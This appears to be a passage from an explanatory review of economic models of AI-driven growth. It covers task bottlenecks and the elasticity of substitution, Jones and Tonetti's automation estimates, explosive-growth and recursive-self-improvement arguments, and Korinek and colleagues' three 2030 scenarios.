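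Korinek and Suh's scenarios are hard to tell apart early on. Two years after the start, the share of tasks that only people can do is 38.4 percent in the business-as-usual scenario and 35.3 percent in the scenario that reaches full automation in 20 years. Exposure estimates can double depending on the cut-off, so they could not detect a gap of about three percentage points.

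## How far do tasks that resist automation hold back growth?

Until AI can do every task, output depends on the tasks that only people can do. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs nurses, and a builder with free architectural drawings needs bricklayers. Economists call such work a bottleneck task, or a weak link. Forecasters who rely on Hulten's theorem can mostly ignore bottlenecks because they expect small gains from AI. Forecasters who expect large gains have to account for them, and much of their disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

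### How easily buyers switch

The elasticity of substitution measures how much the relative quantities people buy change in response to a change in relative prices. It also sets the size of Baqaee and Farhi's correction to Hulten's theorem. If coffee becomes 10 percent cheaper compared with tea and a household responds by buying 20 percent more coffee relative to tea, the elasticity is 2. A restaurant can't substitute dishwashing for cooking as easily, because a meal needs both. If dishwashing became 10 percent cheaper compared with cooking, the restaurant might change the cutlery between courses and use 3 percent more dishwashing per meal, an elasticity of 0.3.

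The household spends a larger share of its budget on coffee, while the restaurant spends a smaller share on dishwashing. At an elasticity of exactly one, the shares stay the same. Below one, every improvement in a task shrinks that task's share of costs, so the next improvement is worth less. Cooking makes up more and more of the restaurant's costs, and only improvements in cooking can reduce them much further.

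### When part of the work becomes free

Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy's work free, where s is the share of total costs that this work used to account for. Economists usually write output, Y, as

Y^(−k) = s·y₁^(−k) + (1 − s)·y₂^(−k), with k = (1 − e)/e

where e is the elasticity, y₁ is the amount of work that AI takes over and y₂ is the amount of all other work. Each quantity starts at 1.

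When e is below one, k is positive. As y₁ grows without limit, y₁^(−k) shrinks to zero and only the second term remains. Solving for Y gives

Y = (1 − s)^(−e/(1−e)) × y₂

If the freed workers and machines stay idle, y₂ remains at 1 and output rises by the factor (1 − s)^(−e/(1−e)). If they move to the remaining tasks, those tasks go from having a share 1 − s of all workers and machines to having all of them. That raises y₂ to 1/(1 − s), and output rises by the factor

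(1 − s)^(−1/(1−e))

With e = 0.5 and s = 0.5, output doubles if the freed workers and machines stay idle and quadruples if they move.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for the average speed of a journey. If a commuter travels half the distance by train and half by bus, and each half takes 30 minutes, making the train instantaneous would halve the travel time and double the average speed. If the city then used the railway's staff and money to make the buses twice as fast, the trip would take 15 minutes, a quarter of the original time.

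The table shows how many times larger output becomes when AI transforms half of the economy's work.

| Elasticity | Work becomes free, freed workers idle | Work becomes free, freed workers move | Work becomes ten times as productive, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.0 |

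As the elasticity of substitution between tasks approaches one, the gains from free work grow without limit, because unlimited amounts of that work can then make up for a shortage of everything else. But a tenfold improvement in that work raises output only two- or threefold, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity therefore matters most in forecasts where AI can do practically unlimited work.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

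Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to history. As machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by x percent a year, this crowding raises labour productivity by x/(1 − e) percent a year, where e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh's model follows the same rule with an elasticity of 0.5, so its output can grow twice as fast as the human share of tasks declines.

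To find x, the two Stanford economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches and summarises documents, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to be one that people could do and that firms already did in 1950, such as fitting tyres in a car factory. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. On average, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share therefore fell by about 1.7 percent a year, from 67 to 19 percent.

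Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, so the crowding of workers into fewer tasks should have raised labour's productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. In their accounts it grew by 2.3 percent. This implies that people did not get better at individual tasks, unless something else was holding productivity back. They guess that a graduate without a computer writes essays not much better today than in 1950. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then.

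The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to refine and repeat it. The choice of elasticity matters less here. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss from freezing automation in 1950 is still at least 57 percent.

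### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to simulate future growth. Automation raises output, part of which funds research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. In one version, machines keep the lead over people that they have had in private business. In the other, they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
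|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and Jones and Tonetti keep revising them. Their January draft put output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, and those older numbers still circulate. In slides from May that share the title of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts the slow version's gain at 15 percent instead of 13 and the fast version's growth in 2040 at 13 percent.

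Jones and Tonetti model three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version of the model, growth explodes in the first case, eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year in the second, and moves slowly towards 19 percent a year in the third. The three paths look the same until nearly 2100, so for about 75 years nobody could tell whether an explosion was coming. If machines improve as fast as computers and no tasks are reserved for people, income becomes infinite before 2060.

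AI optimists would consider a growth explosion in 2060 late, but even before then, growth in the fast version is far above most forecasts in this field. The label "weak links" can obscure this. In the model, weak links delay the largest gains, while the assumed pace of automation determines whether growth in the 2030s is near 2 percent or well above 6 percent.

### What would free cognitive work be worth?

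Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much GDP would rise if AI did certain work for free tomorrow. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. For cognitive work, they assume that labour receives two-thirds of GDP and that AI automates half of that, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that third would raise GDP by only 18 percent (the formula gives closer to 19).

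Jones has published a similar calculation under his own name. Replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent if that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, according to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the journal that printed the calculation. The blog does not give the elasticity, but the formula for idle workers produces 19 percent when e is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports from a newer version of the joint paper. An earlier version of Jones's essay apparently had a gain of about 50 percent over a decade, judging by a complaint about its arithmetic in Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail*. That matches the formula's result when a third of the economy is automated and e is 0.5.

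Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the amount of all other work fixed, so it leaves the displaced workers idle. The calculation behind Jones's 19 percent seems to do the same. The table shows what happens if the displaced workers move to that other work instead.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Elasticity | GDP gain, workers idle | GDP gain, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
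| One third | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| One half | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

The gain from moving workers is about four to seven times larger in the last two rows. Spread over 30 years, a 138 percent gain would add almost 3 percentage points a year to growth, more than doubling the current rate.

Assuming that displaced workers stay idle is reasonable for the first few years, when an accountant who loses her job can't simply become an electrician, but not over three decades, in which most of the workforce turns over. Assuming that they all move to other work overstates the gain, because it counts every displaced analyst as fully productive in a kitchen or on a building site. Jones and Tonetti's long-run model lets workers move, so their small static estimates and their historical accounts rest on opposite assumptions about displaced labour. The 19 percent is a short-run figure rather than a ceiling on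 what AI could do.

### How good is the evidence for a low elasticity?

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI will do and the tasks it won't. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because the studies also capture firms automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

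That reasoning supports a value below one, but not 0.3 in particular, because an upper limit of 0.7 allows any lower value. If half of the economy's work became free and workers moved to the rest, output would rise 2.7-fold at 0.3 and tenfold at 0.7.

Spending on computers gives a second kind of evidence. The price of computing has collapsed, so its share of income should fall if the elasticity of substitution is below one. In Jones and Tonetti's data, computers earned about 3.7 percent of private business income before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, 4.3 percent at its height and 3.0 percent recently. Computers also took on new tasks during those years, which alone would have raised their share, so the fall is stronger evidence of an elasticity below one than it would otherwise be.

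The evidence is harder to interpret once software is included. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, published by AI Frontiers, puts business investment in computer equipment and software at about 4 percent of GDP, its highest level. A share that has held steady or grown while prices collapsed could reflect either a higher elasticity or a steady supply of new tasks for computers. Separating the two explanations requires an independent count of tasks in addition to the spending data, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to get one.

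Jones also notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. Weak links would explain this steady growth, but so would new ideas becoming harder to find, and Jones allows that each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing.

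Jones also uses the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and their pay is higher. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and automating it makes the others more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job. These cases illustrate complementarity between tasks within an occupation, but they can't be used to estimate its size across the whole economy.

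### Does the past pace carry forward?

Optimists object that a model fitted to past technologies such as tractors and mainframes will naturally project a future that resembles the past. Dominic Coey makes this case in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft. He accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a measurement of past automation, but sees nothing in the model that is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago.

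One of his complaints is that investors in the model can't direct research at the bottlenecks, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, they would have good reason to do so, since bottleneck tasks take up a growing share of spending. This is a good objection to the shape of the projection. But firms have had strong reasons to automate nursing and construction for decades and have mostly failed, so better incentives alone won't remove a bottleneck.

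Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" as a third input beside machines and people, with a supply that grows through investment. This would change less than it seems, because the model already lets machines completely replace people at any task machines can do. The effect on growth depends on which tasks digital workers can do, and adding them as an input does not settle that.

His most damaging point is that Jones and Tonetti assume a machine either does a task or has no effect on how well a person does it, although the trials behind the standard formula mostly measured AI assisting people. They also assume that people's productivity on their tasks improves by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI raised that rate to 2 percent on the tasks people still do, output would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster with no extra automation. If some tasks always stayed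 human, growth would eventually settle at 2 percent instead of 0.5.

Coey doubts that parameters estimated on the past will hold once AI helps scientists search and recombine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version partly addresses his criticism about pace because it assumes a sharp break with history. But it keeps the same structure, so it can't show what a different one would do. Coey concedes that he has suggested extensions without building them.

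### Robots

The two sides' timelines differ most for physical work. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and helping dementia patients through the night for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots.

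He argues that AI learning now transfers across tasks, so training a robot just requires spending on data and computing power, and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of tasks AI can complete has been rising quickly, and he claims that this pattern will extend to physical work.

That last step is the weak one, because METR's measurements cover work done on a computer, where a system can practise easily and mistakes do little harm. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Robots that matched human workers in 2030 would also have to be built in enormous numbers before they noticeably affected national output. However, Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the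 latest, and in 2017 for the computer industry, so they contain almost no evidence about recent robots.

Bayesian Investor adds that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is true of the elasticity between people and machines, but if energy becomes the scarce input, as he expects after 2030, the same formula applies with energy in place of labour.

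### Land, energy and minerals

Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough limit on how far output can rise. Suppose that inputs in fixed supply, such as land, earn 10 percent of income and that everything else becomes unlimited. Workers can't be converted into land, so the formula for idle resources applies, and output can rise by at most a factor of 10^(e/(1−e)), where e is the elasticity of substitution. That factor is 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3, 10 at 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.75. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach the 2.7-fold limit in less than four years and the tenfold limit in about nine.

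A physical limit of this kind would therefore end a growth explosion but might not prevent one from starting. The calculation is pessimistic because it allows no new mines or power stations and no better use of land. Its result also depends on the assumed elasticity, and economists know even less about how well abundant machines could replace scarce land than about how well they replace people. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages during an explosion could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

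### Work that people want people to do

People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer it, even if robots could do them. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by Pascual Restrepo, who expects hospitality, live performance and entertainment to remain human because they would take a lot of computing power to replicate and growth does not depend on them. In his model, wages then stop rising with GDP because AI does all the work that growth requires.

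Restrepo and Jones disagree about whether such work is a weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so a shortage of waiters or musicians holds back everything else. Restrepo assumes the rest of the economy can grow without these services. A factory in which robots build more robots, for example, doesn't need musicians. Bayesian Investor takes the same view, saying that the tasks that resist automation won't be ones Elon Musk needs to expand his businesses.

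Output from automated factories could grow very fast while GDP grew slowly, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If households bought all the manufactured goods they wanted and spent most of their income on human teachers, carers and performers, GDP growth would mostly reflect how fast those people became more productive. Economists call this the Baumol cost disease, after William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive relative to other goods. How strongly this would apply to AI depends on who receives the income from automation. Measured growth would stay high for longer if owners reinvested that income in more machines than if households spent it on services provided by people.

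## Can growth explode if AI speeds up research?

Bottleneck tasks limit how much output rises when machines take over a given amount of work. Automating research could raise output further, because research results accumulate and any number of people can use the same idea, such as a programming language, at once. If AI produced ideas, and the income from those ideas paid for more AI, growth could in principle reinforce itself. Whether this happens depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

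### The production of ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by TFP, and R is research input, such as scientists, laboratories and computing power. The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and is below one if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and c is a constant.

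If research input stays fixed, A keeps rising, the right-hand side shrinks and growth fades. Steady growth therefore requires research input to keep growing, as in all semi-endogenous models:

growth of ideas = (λ/β) × growth of research input

The ratio λ/β is the long-run multiplier. If it is 0.32, doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by 25 percent.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how fast research is getting harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of US researchers from research spending and the pay of skilled workers, then divided TFP growth by that number to get research productivity. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen, so research productivity has dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Research productivity has also fallen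 in crops, medicine and computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip recently took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Returns to research can still be high in a field where ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year over that period and research effort by about 7 percent, which gives a multiplier of 5. The multiplier for the whole US economy is far lower. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which they take from Bloom and his colleagues. This figure is rough, partly because American TFP also benefits from foreign research.

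### Why a one-off boost fades

Suppose the multiplier is 0.35, ideas grow by 1 percent a year, and doubling research input doubles the flow of new ideas. AI then raises research input by 28 log points (an increase of 0.28 in its natural logarithm), or 32 percent. If this happened overnight, ideas would start to grow by 1.32 percent a year.

The stock of ideas would then rise above its old path, and the next ideas would be harder to find, so growth would fall back towards 1 percent. The stock would end up 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, log points above the old path, which is about 10 percent. Half of this level effect would take about 22 years to arrive. If AI's contribution instead built up evenly over the four years to 2030, the stock of ideas would be 0.6 percent above its old path by then.

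A gain of 0.6 percent in four years is about 0.15 percentage points a year, roughly twice the annual gain Acemoglu estimates from AI overall. Leaving research out of a ten-year projection can therefore make an already low estimate noticeably lower. But a boost of this size is still far from explosive growth.

### When the loop closes

The boost fades because research input rises once and then follows its old path. If machines do the research, research input can keep rising, because better ideas raise output and part of that output is invested in more machines.

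Output can be written as Y = A × K^b, where A is the stock of ideas, K is everything the economy can build by investing, including AI, and b measures how strongly output depends on K. Doubling K directly raises output by a factor of 2^b. It also doubles research input, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by a factor of 2^m, where m is the long-run multiplier. Together, these effects raise output by a factor of 2^(m+b). If m + b is greater than one, doubling K more than doubles the output available for further investment, so growth accelerates. If m + b is less than one, growth settles down.

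| What machines can do | b | m + b, with m = 0.32 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, but people still work in production | 0.43 | 0.75 | settles |
| All research and production, with strongly diminishing returns | 0.68 | 1.00 | borderline |
| All research and production | 1.00 | 1.32 | accelerates |

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) analyses the case in which machines do all the research and people still work in production. For growth to explode, the multiplier has to exceed labour's share of income. A multiplier of 0.32 is well below a labour share of 57 percent. In their review of these models, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone would speed up that rise but might not cause it.

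Erdil and Besiroglu argue for the case in the last row. Once AI can replace labour, the economy can build every input it needs, so it has increasing returns to scale unless production runs into strongly diminishing returns. They add that this theory fits economic history, since growth accelerated while better technology supported larger populations and stopped accelerating in the mid-20th century, when population growth slowed.

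### How conservative are the assumptions?

Erdil and Besiroglu note that the result holds for b as low as 0.68, and they call the assumption behind this "fairly conservative". Optimists sometimes go further, claiming that explosive growth follows even from highly conservative assumptions. Sceptics reply that falling research productivity weakens the argument.

The sceptics' reply holds only for the first row of the table. The multiplier of 0.32 already accounts for the fall in research productivity. If ideas did not get harder to find, β would be zero and the multiplier would have no limit. An economy that can build its own workers needs only a small multiplier for growth to explode, because b is already close to one.

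The optimists' claim is weaker than it sounds because an m + b above 1 implies that growth accelerates, but not that it will soon become explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power m + b − 1. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would take about 94 years to reach 30 percent growth if m + b were 1.32, and about 1,500 years if it were 1.02.

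The calculation also assumes that AI can replace people at practically every task, which is its least conservative assumption. The value of b could fall as land or energy became a bottleneck, so an economy could meet the condition at first but not later.

A fast start has to come from Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, which leaves out ideas altogether. They suppose that technology stands still and that the economy invests in digital workers, meaning AI systems that each do one person's work. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

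cost of a digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, assuming that an AI needs as much computation as a human brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output passes the test, and the world already invests about 27 percent. If hardware wears out by 30 percent a year, the required rate is 40 percent.

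The result is sensitive to the cost of a digital worker. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise that cost to $150,000 and require the economy to invest all of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to solve this problem, since they halve about every two and a half years and so fall tenfold in a little over eight. They leave out robots, which cost around $100,000 each for jobs such as spot welding. If every digital worker needed one, the required investment rate would be 83 percent.

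They also estimate that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so the first generation of human-level AI would add little to a global workforce of 3.6 billion. Their conclusion is more cautious than the claim about highly conservative assumptions. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

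### Does steady automation speed up growth?

Besiroglu debated Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, in *The Great Inflection?* in June 2023. They took as given AI that can do most or all human tasks, and discussed whether it would bring explosive growth lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy's case rests on a simple version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing new technology requires many tasks, and inventors can't skip any of them. Each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because innovation gets harder. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, workers move to the remaining tasks, which just offsets the increase in hours, and growth stays at 2 percent a year. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

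That fits the 20th century, when machines took over dock work, assembly lines and calculation without any lasting acceleration in growth. Besiroglu replied that even if AI could not do 25 percent of tasks, it might raise output 10- or 100-fold. The bottleneck formula gives a 16-fold rise at an elasticity of 0.5 if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years, that rise would mean growth of 32 percent a year, over 30 years about 10 percent, and over a century about 3 percent. So the two men disagreed mostly about how fast automation would happen.

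Besiroglu expected AI to be faster than earlier machines because one system can take on many tasks with little reorganisation, and because developers can improve it by adding computing power instead of waiting for an engineer's insight. He said that the computation used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and risen 100-million-fold. Doubling at that rate would give only about a million-fold increase. Clancy pointed out that economic growth had not accelerated during that decade. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including robots that do not yet exist, jobs that nobody has recorded as data, crops that need time to grow, licensing rules, and customers who prefer people.

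Besiroglu had answers to several of these. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some drug trials. On regulation, he argued that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60 percent a year, so a hobbyist could afford it in ten years and restrictions would be hard to enforce. As a precedent, his paper with Erdil cites England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers took machines and workers abroad until the government gave up.

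Clancy conceded that no single obstacle would stop explosive growth but argued that many together would. This is in effect the Baumol cost disease, in which slow-growing industries come to set the growth rate of the whole economy. It is his best argument, because explosive growth by their definition has to last a decade, long enough for spending to shift toward those industries. The argument loses its force if AI removes the remaining bottlenecks quickly, and his historical evidence is of little help in judging whether it will, because no earlier machine could do most human work.

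Clancy also distrusted economic models when applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. Besiroglu partly agreed, and ended by calling any estimate from 25 to 75 percent reasonable.

### Loops inside AI research

The economy-wide multiplier is low, but the multiplier for AI software may be higher. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

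The ideas equation gives a condition for Good's prediction. Suppose AI does all AI research, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, which rises only if λ is larger than β, meaning a multiplier above one.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, compares the pace of software progress with growth in the number of researchers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Software has probably improved faster, which implies a multiplier above one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the objection that some research can't be done in parallel, which lowers λ. If β is lower in proportion, the multiplier stays the same, but growth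 accelerates more slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, a tenfold improvement in software raises its growth rate by 58 percent. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the same improvement raises the growth rate by only 26 percent.

Software is one of several feedback loops. AI could also design better chips, and the income from AI could pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments.

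Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth that covers all the feedback loops together. In their model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects combined outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by the same economists in World Commerce Review, this means every dollar the economy spends on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output.

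Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can do so together. Suppose that 1 percent better software increases the yearly additions to software by 0.7 percent and the additions to chip technology by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent better chips increase the additions to chip technology by 0.7 percent and the additions to software by 0.4 percent. If only software or only chips improve, growth fades because 0.7 is less than one. If both improve by 1 percent, the additions to each rise by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

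In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, when output in the model goes to infinity. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances fast enough. The six years begin only after AI has taken over all software research, and the simulation gives no date or probability for that event.

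### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test the loop with current data. They multiply three numbers, and progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than one:

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given ability, has tripled every year. Staff numbers and experimental computing power at the leading companies have also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
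2. The gain in research effort from each extra unit of AI ability, which nobody has measured properly.
3. The gain in AI ability from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ability rises by about 6.5 points each time effective training computation grows 2.7-fold.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, meaning each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

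Their threshold depends heavily on the estimated pace of algorithmic progress. The table keeps their other values and uses the different estimates they cite.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But 9 percent is probably much too high, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and because research needs computing power as well as engineers. If pay makes up a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, making engineers four times as productive raises research effort by about 59 percent, or 3 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

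Each new model also seems to help researchers more than the one before, which the average does not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 17 percent a point, above the central threshold before any allowance for computing costs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

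Shortages could still prevent explosive growth. Better algorithms may work only with larger training runs, which need more chips, power and money. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI may also speed up only part of the research, leaving the rest as a bottleneck.

Faster progress inside AI companies might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, which give quick, checkable answers, without getting much better at nursing or management. Software could then improve explosively while GDP growth barely changed.

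## How much do the results change when one model is run on three sets of assumptions?

Forecasters who disagree about AI usually use different models as well as different assumptions, so it is hard to tell which causes the gap between their forecasts. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues isolated the effect of the assumptions by running a single model of the US economy on three sets of inputs, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. In these scenarios, GDP at the start of 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher, respectively, than it would be without AI.

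The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which sells AI and gains if people expect a lot from it. Two of the inputs also draw on Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. But the team includes Korinek, whose earlier model with Suh gave growth of 18 percent a year, and Charles Jones, whose work with Tonetti explains why bottleneck tasks delay the gains. The team also publishes every equation, so anyone can change an input and recalculate the results.

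Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the team attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and that Anthropic does not say which is likelier. People can easily leave this out when they quote the results. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The figure comes from the extreme scenario, and Clark conceded that it sounded far-fetched.

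### Inputs and results

The model splits workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers do cognitive work, which AI can affect, and they make up 62 percent of employment. AI does not touch the tasks of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. As in Acemoglu's calculation, the first-order gain in TFP is a product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × exposure × adoption share × gain per task

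Labour's share is 0.6 in every scenario. The gain per task is a logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means the cost of a task falls by 36 percent.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (share of all labour tasks) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
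| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP gain, first-order formula (log points) | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| TFP gain, full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain, full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Exposure rises 2.5-fold from the modest to the extreme scenario, the adoption share threefold and the gain per task 2.7-fold. Their product rises 20-fold, and so does the GDP gain.

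The modest scenario's TFP gain of 0.7 percent is close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but it arrives within six years of the model's 2024 starting point, while his takes ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all labour tasks, which is about half of cognitive work, and it does 90 percent of that half without a worker. Financial Express overstates this when it says that AI performs almost all knowledge-based tasks in the scenario.

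Growth of 15.4 percent a year would double the economy in four and a half years, but in this model it could not last much longer than that. The paper's equations imply that if AI did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's gain per task, GDP would settle at about 2.35 times its path without AI. The economy would reach that level after roughly four more years at the 2030 pace. Raising GDP further above that path would require larger gains per task or machines that could do physical work. The 15.4 percent is therefore the growth rate during a very large one-time rise in GDP, whereas Korinek and Suh's 18 percent was a lasting growth rate.

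### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In all three scenarios GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP. The textbook adjustment for extra capital would multiply the TFP gain by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the rest of the GDP gain comes from automation.

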